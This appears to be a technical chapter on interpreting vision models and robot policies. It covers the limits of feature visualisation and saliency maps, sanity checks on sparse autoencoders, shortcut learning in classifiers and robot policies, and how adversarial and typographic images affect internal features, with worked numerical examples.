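Synthetic images made to show exactly what excites a neuron help people less than photographs do, and *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) offers part of an explanation. If a synthetic "cat" image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of cats do. The researchers tested this with images made for the last layer of InceptionV1, where every neuron stands for a known category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between the activations of two photographs from the same category, and 0 is the similarity between those of photographs from different categories, such as a cat and a pizza. The synthetic images scored close to 0 throughout the first two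 thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

Feature visualisation also has a mathematical limit. At best, it gives two images, one for each extreme of a neuron's activation. Suppose the extremes are 0 and 1, and an overseer wants to predict the activation for a stop sign in fog. One neuron might give 0.9 and another 0.1, even though their visualisations are identical. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting the activation from the two images can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint, 0.5. Visualisations can still help in practice, judging by the 82% in the early experiment, but that experiment only used photographs near the two extremes.

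Anyone with access to a network can also manipulate its visualisations so that they no longer match what its neurons do. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. The evidence for InceptionV1's curve detectors is stronger because it never depended on visualisation alone.

Saliency maps have a similar history. A saliency map highlights the pixels that matter to a single decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient

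$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the image and $S$ is the network's score for, say, "stop sign". A pixel is bright if a small change to it would change the score a lot.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and separately trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images. A map that stays the same in either case cannot explain how the trained network connects images with labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced maps that hardly changed when the weights became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple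 program that involves no trained network. A crisp outline of a bird can therefore look like a good explanation to a person whether or not the network has learned anything about birds.

A method that fails these checks on some images may pass them on others. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers still use the randomisation check, for example on a vision transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it is a minimum requirement, and even a good map shows only where the evidence is. If the stop sign lights up, the network might be using its colour, its shape or the word on it.

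### Do trained SAEs beat random ones?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) applied the same idea to SAEs in language models, but vision researchers use the same kinds of SAE.

The first test used artificial data with known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features, out of 3,200 possible ones. The SAEs had the right dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance in the activations. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones, which is a problem for an overseer, who may care most about something that rarely happens.

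Nobody knows the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions partly frozen at random values. In one version, the dictionary directions were random and fixed, and only the encoder could learn when to use them. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

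One language model read the texts that most activated a feature and wrote a label describing them. To score the label, another model used it to predict which of 100 texts would activate the feature. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a modified version of this procedure cut the cost about 150-fold, which made it practical for large dictionaries. The other measures were how well the SAE rebuilt the activations, how well single features identified a topic (a decoding test), and whether swapping feature values changed one fact in the model's output without changing others (an intervention test).

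| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Decoding a topic from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These numbers are weaker evidence against SAEs than they look, because most of the close matches come from the soft-frozen version, which can learn a good deal. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to consist of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any direction perpendicular to it. It can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in a layer of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With completely frozen directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, clearly below the trained SAE. But even these SAEs matched the trained one on decoding in one setting, at 0.70. With tens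 of thousands of features, some will fit almost any topic by chance. A developer who reports only that an SAE feature decodes "stop sign present" has therefore given very little evidence that the feature means that.

Rare features can also turn off when the input changes but its meaning doesn't. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reworded texts without changing their meaning and checked which features of a language model's TopK SAE stayed active. Common features nearly always did. Among rare features, the share that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% when the researchers raised $k$, the number of features the SAE keeps, from 32 to 128. A larger $k$ improves reconstruction, but it also means the SAE keeps more features that score only just high enough. If the last feature kept scores 0.51 and the next one 0.50, a slight rewording can swap them.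 Similarly, a car's feature for an overturned lorry might turn off when the light changes, and the overseer could wrongly conclude that the car had failed to detect the lorry.

### Checking vision SAEs against human labels

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for images that is close to the new-scenes test. The test started with photographs in which people had already labelled the attributes of birds or the objects in a scene. An image editor then changed one thing in each photograph, such as giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a street. A classifier and a manual check confirmed the edits.

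For every label, the researchers first found the SAE feature, or the group of up to three features, that best matched it in the original photographs. Then they checked whether the group responded to the edit. Let $z$ be 1 if any feature in the group is active before the edit and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat{z}$ be the same after it. Averaging the change over all image pairs gives

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \big(\hat{z}^{(p)} - z^{(p)}\big), \qquad \text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

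where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is for the property that the edit adds and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ for the one it removes. Suppose the editor erases the stop sign from 100 street scenes, and the "stop sign" group switches off in 70 of them and on in 5. Then $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.65, nothing was added, and the score is 0.65.

SAEs trained on activations from CLIP and DINOv2 matched human labels clearly better than an untrained SAE or random activations, both of which scored close to zero. Several established measures did not reliably separate the trained SAEs from these baselines, and the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on one of them. However, supervised linear probes matched the labels much better than the trained SAEs did, so when labels already exist, probes work better and take less effort.

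As TopK SAE dictionaries for the bird photographs grew, their match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, but their response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A feature in a larger dictionary might match "spotted breast" because it responds to another trait of the species that have spots. It would then pass the decoding test but fail when the spots appear on a different bird. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. Their edits change the image, not the network, so a high score does not replace the intervention test.

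Nobody can edit images to test every possible label, so automatic scoring is attractive. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the scoring procedure used for language models to vision. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4-by-4 grid over the image. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images, proposes a label, and uses it to predict the activations for ten other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. As expected, shuffling the captions reduced the correlation to about zero.

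Across 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset, the SAEs explained between 89% and 99% of the variance, but average label scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence for good labels, and in robot policies it can even occur alongside collapsed behaviour. Some of the low scores may result from the captioning, since a caption of a small grid cell loses much of the information the encoder captured. The evidence that people would agree with the automatic scores is also weak. In a survey of 16 people, human and automatic scores correlated at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87 and the survey covered only two features, "branches" and "water".

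### The case for SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs". Some of their results support that reading. When all the artificial features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another kind of SAE found 3 out of 3,200. The right design can evidently find true features under favourable conditions. The image-editing results also show that vision SAEs learn something that untrained ones lack, although a soft-frozen SAE would be a stronger baseline.

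Defenders can also object to some of the measures. One common measure penalises a dictionary if its directions overlap. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that an overlap has no effect on a reconstruction unless both features are active at once. They define the interference between features $i$ and $j$ as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i^\top d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

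where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the directions and $z_i$ and $z_j$ the activations. The toy features "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper about to close" had an overlap of 0.6. If the SAE activates both at strength 1 in a tenth of the frames, the interference is 0.06, and if it never activates them together, it is zero. The overlap is the same in both cases, so a measure based on directions alone cannot tell them apart.

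Some of the faults also look fixable. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps a feature ranked above its closest competitors when the wording changes. This raised by 8.83 percentage points the share of rare features that stayed active on new texts, with little loss in reconstruction.

I think the best reason to keep using SAEs is that a probe can only find what somebody thought to label. The car's developer can train a probe for stop signs, but probably wouldn't think to train one for a particular brand of billboard that happened to stand near many junctions in the training data. An SAE might produce a billboard feature without a label for it, but it might also miss the billboards, as explanations often miss shortcuts that nobody suspects. If the feature does turn up, the developer can erase billboards from test images and clamp the feature in a simulator before deciding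 whether the car has a problem.

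## Spurious cues in image classifiers and robot policies

If a car learned to brake for billboards, its training would have worked as designed, because training rewards any cue that predicts the right answer, even a spurious one. Relying on a spurious cue is called shortcut learning.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

Take a classifier that has to separate waterbirds from landbirds. Suppose 95% of the birds in its training photographs appear on the matching background (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and 5% do not. Training lowers the average error over all photographs:

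$$e = 0.95\,e_{\text{matching}} + 0.05\,e_{\text{rare}}$$

Getting every bird in the rare group wrong adds only five percentage points to the average.

Suppose also that the bird is clearly visible in 70% of the photographs in each group, and that its shape always gives the right answer in those photographs. In the other 30%, the bird is small or blurred, and its shape gives the right answer two-thirds of the time.

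| What the classifier relies on | Accuracy on all photographs | Accuracy on the rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 90% | 90% |
| Background only | 95% | 0% |
| Shape if clear, background otherwise | 98.5% | 70% |

Training favours the classifier in the last row. It has learned what the birds look like, but it still relies on the background in unclear cases, so it gets 30% of the rare group wrong. It would also score highest on a test set collected in the same way, even with a million more photographs in the same proportions. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst.

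### The photographer's tag and the bird feeder

Models that succeed through shortcuts are often called "Clever Hans" predictors. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

The best-known case in computer vision also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older design that summarises local edge patterns and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They scored almost equally on horses, with 81.60 out of 100 for the network and 80.45 for the older design.

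The researchers then made saliency maps with a method that divides a classifier's score among the pixels. The horse and rider received the largest shares in the network's maps, but in the older classifier's maps the largest shares went to the lower left corner, where a photographer's tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Nobody had noticed the tag when the benchmark was set up. The older classifier no longer found a horse when the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, and it reported a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car.

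The neural network also used a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they looked through its maps by hand but found when they grouped similar maps automatically. In one group, made from aeroplane pictures, the maps had their highest values along the borders. The network needs square inputs, so the developers had padded the pictures by repeating the border pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain strips of blue sky. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output.

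Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They took a network's last hidden layer and split the score for each category $k$ into components:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Each component follows one direction in which the category's training photographs vary. For "hummingbird", one component picked out the bird feeders that appear in about 15% of the photographs. A person looked at ten components per category, each shown with a synthetic image and the five photographs that activated it most. This took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful spurious features remained across 233 categories.

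Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature harmful if it can trigger a label when the object is absent. To test for this, they collected real photographs that showed the feature without the object. Networks labelled empty feeders as hummingbirds and graffiti as freight cars. They even labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a "bee" category.

Their repair subtracts the harmful components whenever they raise the score:

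$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\}$$

where $S_k$ is the set of harmful components. Suppose a picture of a bee on a feeder scores 9 for "hummingbird" and 6 for "bee", and the feeder component contributes 5 of the 9. The repair lowers "hummingbird" to 4, and "bee" wins.

The researchers measured the effect by calculating how often a real picture of the category scores higher than a picture showing only the cue. For the network they had searched, this rate rose from 0.630 to 0.763, where 1 is perfect, while ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost accuracy came from test pictures in which the object was not visible and the network had used the cue to answer correctly. The repair helped ConvNeXt-L, a much more accurate classifier, less. Its rate rose from 0.803 to 0.819, with no change in accuracy. ConvNeXt-L had less room to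 improve, and the components came from a different network.

### Removing location heads from CLIP

CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, can classify birds without any training on that task. It compares an image's vector with the vectors for descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird" and chooses the closest description. Each of its attention layers has several heads, which work in parallel and pass on different information. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) showed that CLIP's image vector is largely a sum of direct contributions from the heads in the last four layers.

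These contributions lie in the same space as the caption vectors, so sentences can describe them. For each head, an algorithm searched 3,498 candidate sentences for those that best explained how the head's output varied across pictures. One head matched sentences about shapes, such as triangles and ovals, and another matched descriptions of places, such as "Photo captured in the Arizona desert".

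The researchers used these descriptions on Waterbirds, a dataset that places cut-out birds on land or water backgrounds. They labelled the heads by hand and replaced the output of every location head with its average over many pictures, so that it no longer varied with the background. For comparison, they did the same to ten randomly chosen heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

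| CLIP model | Worst-group accuracy before | After removing random heads (best of five) | After removing location heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

The repair worked best on ViT-L, with a gain of 25 points, although removing random heads produced a gain of up to ten points. ViT-H, the largest model, still performed worse than chance on its worst group.

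Labelling heads by hand takes work, and the labels can be inconclusive. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, automated the search. Using pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds, they compared those CLIP got wrong with those it got right, and flagged the heads that played a larger role in the wrong answers. They then replaced the flagged heads' outputs with averages and strengthened the heads that helped identify the bird. On ViT-L, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.5% to 74.6%, while the earlier method reached 61.8% when they reran it. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 84.1%.

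Some of the suspect heads seemed to link the background to the bird rather than encode the background itself. Removing them harmed CLIP's recognition of backgrounds much less than removing the background heads did. Such selective removal would be useful in a robot, which may need to know that it is next to water even if that should not affect how it identifies a bird.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

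Both CLIP repairs began with a known problem. Gandelsman and colleagues knew that the background misled CLIP, and Yeo and colleagues had to know which pictures had mismatched backgrounds, or have CLIP guess. An overseer who suspects that a model relies on a cue can check by adding the cue to some pictures and removing it from others. Discovering a cue is harder, because the overseer doesn't know what to add or remove.

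In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted spurious cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures for one category. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures switched more than 85% of them to that category, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every cue.

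They tested saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation. Training-point rankings list the training pictures that most influenced a decision, and concept activation measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined with examples.

Saliency maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the picture. But they also tended to highlight it for normal models, which did not rely on it, so a developer could get a false alarm. When the picture had no tag, the maps did not reliably reveal that the model had learned to use one. None of the saliency methods reliably exposed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

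The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who saw only the predictions gave the shortcut model a median of 4. Those who also saw an explanation but had not been told about possible cues gave it a 3, whichever explanation they saw. The explanations made them less confident, but not enough to reject the model. Participants shown training-point rankings also gave the normal model a 3, so the rankings did not help them tell the two models apart. Among participants who had been told about possible cues, only those using concept activation rejected the shortcut model, with a median of 2. That method requires a person to name the concept to test, so it would not have helped without the warning.

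*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Its evidence comes from comparing explanations of models with and without a planted cue, but a developer who doesn't suspect a cue is unlikely to have a second model without it to compare against.

SAEs look better suited to discovery, since they need no labels. However, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that SAEs can help when a spurious feature is simple but "often fail on OOD data" (out-of-distribution data, which is unlike the training data). Their claim rests on two 2024 studies of language models, so it is only indirect evidence about vision. But one reason for such failures probably applies to images too. If two properties always occur together in the data, training doesn't reward an SAE for separating them.

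The SAE loss from the robot example shows why. Let "waterbird" have the direction (1, 0) and "water" the direction (0, 1). If the two always occur together at strength 1, every activation is (1, 1). An SAE can rebuild it from two features at strength 1, with a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$, or from one diagonal feature at strength 1.41, with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favors the single feature. When a waterbird appears on land, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot product with the diagonal is 0.71. Water without a bird gives the same value. An overseer could label the feature "waterbird" or "water" and could not tell from the original pictures which label was wrong. The same problem arises in robot policies when an object always stood in one place during training. Grant and colleagues point out that steering a single feature cannot separate the object from its position.

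The successful discoveries used many pictures that contained the cue. The tag appeared on a fifth of the horse pictures and the feeder in 15% of the hummingbird pictures, and both were easy to recognise once an algorithm had grouped similar cases. I expect these searches to do worse at finding a faint blur, or a cue that appears in one picture in a thousand.

### How an agent's actions change its cues

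An agent's actions affect what its camera records next, and Pim de Haan and colleagues showed in 2019 how this can mislead an agent trained by imitation. In their example, a network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver that show a dashboard light coming on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake when the light is on instead of when someone steps into the road. The researchers called this causal confusion, because the network mistakes an effect of braking for its cause. A network that cannot see the dashboard has less information but may drive better, because it has to learn the real reason for braking.

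The bad rule can do well in testing. Suppose the recordings contain 6,000 frames and the driver brakes 20 times, for several seconds each time. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it. That makes 40 errors in 6,000 frames, or 99.3% accuracy.

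On the road, a network following the same rule never brakes, because the light now comes on only when the network itself brakes. In the recordings, the human driver's braking turned the light on. Replaying recorded frames would not reveal the problem. To find it, the overseer has to let the network drive, preferably in a simulator, or change the light while keeping the road the same.

The sight of its own arm can mislead a robot policy in a similar way. Suppose that whenever the arm appeared on the left of the image in the demonstrations, it was moving to the left-hand bowl. If the policy wrongly starts moving the arm left, the arm's position in the image becomes further evidence for going left, so a small early error can grow. Changing the surroundings can also expose a shortcut. For example, a game-playing agent may pursue the wrong goal in a new level if the correct goal always appeared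 with a particular cue in training.

### Why robot data invites shortcuts

Robot datasets contain many accidental cues because of how laboratories collect them. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings drawn from many smaller datasets, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Each dataset has little visual variety and hardly overlaps with the others, so the background can reveal which dataset a picture comes from, and therefore which tasks are likely. When three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the data.

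Xing and colleagues describe the problem with a formula. Let $u$ stand for what matters to the task, such as the instruction, and $v$ for what does not, such as the camera's viewpoint. Mutual information, $I(u,v)$, measures in bits how much one reveals about the other, and entropy, $H$, measures how varied each one is. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints,

$$\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

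where $C$ adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within both datasets. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint gives away the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, $C$ is 8 and the result falls to 0.33.

Variety alone does not remove the shortcut, though. In both cases the viewpoint still gives exactly one bit of information, which is the dataset the picture comes from. The result falls only because there is more left to learn beyond that bit. Removing the shortcut requires the datasets to share tasks and viewpoints.

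The experiments support this. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave every task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on new combinations dropped to zero. On a real arm, they fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on recordings of two objects, each filmed from a different camera position. When the positions were swapped, the policy succeeded 20% of the time and had a shortcut score of 0.6, where 0 means no shortcut behaviour. Adding recordings of a third object from both positions raised success to 75% and lowered the score to 0. Generating artificial views from the missing positions also helped, with 55% success and a score of 0.15.

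### Locating a shortcut inside a policy

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) looked for where in the network a shortcut takes effect. They trained policies on two simulated tasks, each with its own camera viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. $\pi_0$ attempted the task that matched the viewpoint in 99% of the swapped trials and never completed the instructed one. SmolVLA, a much smaller policy, never took the shortcut, but it completed only 10% of the tasks with swapped viewpoints.

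To see which way a policy leans before the arm moves, the researchers averaged its activations at the positions where it computes actions. They compared this average, $h$, with two reference points from the training combinations. One reference, $c_{\text{task}}$, has the same instruction, and the other, $c_{\text{cue}}$, has the same viewpoint:

$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

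If $h$ is 8 units from the task reference and 4 from the cue reference, and the references are 10 apart, then $m$ is 0.4. A positive value means the policy leans towards the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, $m$ had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the policy took the shortcut. Calculating $m$ requires only the first frame of each recording, so the arm's movements cannot affect it.

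The researchers then blocked information in the image or the instruction from reaching the action positions, one layer at a time. In all three models they examined, information from the image pushed the activations towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction pushed them back in later layers. In the models that took the shortcut, this effect was weak or even pushed the activations towards the cue.

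The proposed repair, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier during training that predicts the task from the image vectors. Training adjusts the classifier to predict accurately and the visual part of the policy to make those predictions fail. As a result, the image vectors keep shifting, and the instruction becomes the more reliable guide to the task.

| Policy | Success on swapped pairs | Shortcut rate | Success on trained pairs |
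|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |

The averages for $\pi_{0.5}$ obscure a large difference between training runs: the repair worked in two of the three, but the third policy still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. The method also worked on a real robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. One policy had followed the cup's colour and a background towel in every swapped trial, but followed the instruction in all of them after scrubbing.

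After the repair, a linear probe could still decode the task from the image vectors, but this cue no longer decided what the robot did. An overseer relying on the probe would have wrongly concluded that the repair had failed. Measuring the instruction's influence inside the network can mislead in the other direction. Simply penalising attention to the image raised the instruction's measured share of influence above 90% in every model, yet $\pi_0$ still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped trials.

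*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) uses a similar swap to test policies that learn to predict future states. A version that did not separate viewpoint from the rest of the prediction still never succeeded on swapped pairs.

Both tests require researchers to choose a cue in advance. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead trains SAEs on a policy's activations during whole rollouts and looks for features that accompany a particular kind of failure. This could reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, but each candidate feature would still need an intervention test. Xing and colleagues do not identify which cues policies learn from a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, and they call for interpretability tools that could find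 them automatically.

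## Adversarial images and what they do to internal features

An adversarial image is made deliberately to cause a wrong output or one the attacker chose, unlike the horse pictures, where the photographer's tag wasn't added to fool a classifier. It may be a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice, or an ordinary scene with a conspicuous printed patch. An overseer needs to know how such an image affects the network's internal activations, and whether a monitor that reads them would detect it.

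### How faint changes add up

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Someone who knows the weights can move every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, always in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by

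$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 0.015. For small enough changes, a deep network behaves roughly like a single weighted sum, so it copes much better with camera noise than with an equally faint change chosen to alter its output.

A patch covers a small part of the image, often around 5%, but the attacker can choose its pixels freely. In a VLA, attention can carry information from the patch to the positions that compute the movement.

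### Three explanations

The arithmetic doesn't explain why networks learn weights that leave them so exposed. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, blamed the data. They argued that photographs contain patterns that predict the category well but that a faint change can reverse. Let $y$ be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let $f(x)$ measure some pattern in image $x$. The pattern is useful if the left-hand average is positive, and robust if the right-hand one is too:

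$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Here $\delta$ is any change the attacker may make. Suppose ear shape gives a value of +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a permitted change can shift that value by up to 0.3. In the worst case 0.7 remains, so ear shape is robust. If a faint fur texture gives the same values but a permitted change can shift them by up to 3, the worst case is −2, which points to the wrong class, so the texture is not robust. Ordinary training rewards both patterns equally.

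To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs in ten categories and picked a random category for each. They altered each photograph slightly so that a trained network assigned it to that category, then relabelled it to match. The altered photographs look badly mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on them correctly classified 63.3% of normal photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. The faint changes must have contained patterns that help to recognise real objects. The researchers concluded that as long as a model relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

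Critics doubt that this explanation is complete. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that if the fragile patterns were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Others stress geometry. A space with 150,528 dimensions has so many directions that an image can be far from the boundary between two categories in most of them and very close in a few. Some of those close spots may be accidents of one network's training.

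Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found both kinds. They showed each altered image to four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 3/255, about 40% of the successful images hardly affected the other networks. At 8/255, only 0.2% fell into that group. Weak attacks therefore often exploit a weakness specific to one network, while stronger ones mostly use patterns that all the networks have learned. The team also repeated the relabelling experiment with images designed not to affect other networks, and the new network scored 11.3%, little better than guessing.

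A third explanation is superposition, in which the reading for a feature $j$ also picks up the features that overlap with it:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v_j$ is the feature's direction and $a_j$ its true strength. Suppose "gripper about to close" has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 200 unrelated features. An image that activates all 200 at a strength of 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as if the gripper really were about to close. Natural images rarely activate features in such a combination, but an attacker can search for one.

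Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that had to represent many categories in fewer dimensions. The resulting overlaps between categories predicted the attacks almost exactly. When every category had its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The team also trained vision transformers on photographs in ten categories, with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on other categories with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Interference in that layer is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but it can't be the only cause.

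The explanations lead to different expectations about what an overseer would find:

| Explanation | Inside the attacked network | In a separately trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile but real patterns | The features that normally support the wrong answer are active | Usually the same mistake |
| A blind spot in one network | No recognisable evidence for the wrong answer | Usually the correct answer |
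| Interference | Many unrelated features are weakly active | The same mistake if its features overlap in a similar way |

Oversight is hardest if the first explanation holds, because the activations look like real evidence for the wrong answer. A blind spot is easier to expose. In Crawford and colleagues' experiment, small random shifts, rotations and colour changes restored the right answer for 86% of the images designed to fool only one network, but for fewer than 5% of ordinary adversarial images.

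### The apple labelled "iPod"

Some attacks require only a handwritten label. Goh and colleagues, who found CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

Because CLIP's neurons also respond to written names, the word pushes the image's vector towards the caption "a photo of an iPod". A small push can be enough, because CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities. If the image's similarity is 0.28 to the iPod caption and 0.25 to another caption, the odds in favour of the iPod caption are $e^{3}$, or about 20 to 1.

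This mistake is much easier to understand than one caused by faint noise. The network recognized the word correctly but used it as evidence about the object, probably because captions in its training data often repeated text visible in the picture. Text is therefore a spurious cue that an attacker can add at will.

*Dyslexify* (2025) trained linear probes on every layer of CLIP models of several sizes. In all of them, information about words written in the image appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers. Attention heads added this information, and the layers between them tended to obscure it. The proposed defence removes the contributions of selected heads to the single vector that summarises the whole image. OpenVLA passes on the vectors of individual patches instead, so the defence would probably do little for a robot of that design.

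Joseph and colleagues (2025) suppressed SAE features rather than heads in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They compared ordinary photographs with copies that had a misleading word added, and identified the features in CLIP's last layer that reacted to the word. The table gives accuracy on three collections of photographs with misleading text. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, learns an addition to the captions and leaves the image side unchanged.

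| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Suppressed SAE features | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Suppressing features removed just over half of the errors on the last collection. It removed less than a fifth on the other two, although some of the errors that remained there may be unrelated to the text. The earlier method did about as well without changing the visual features.

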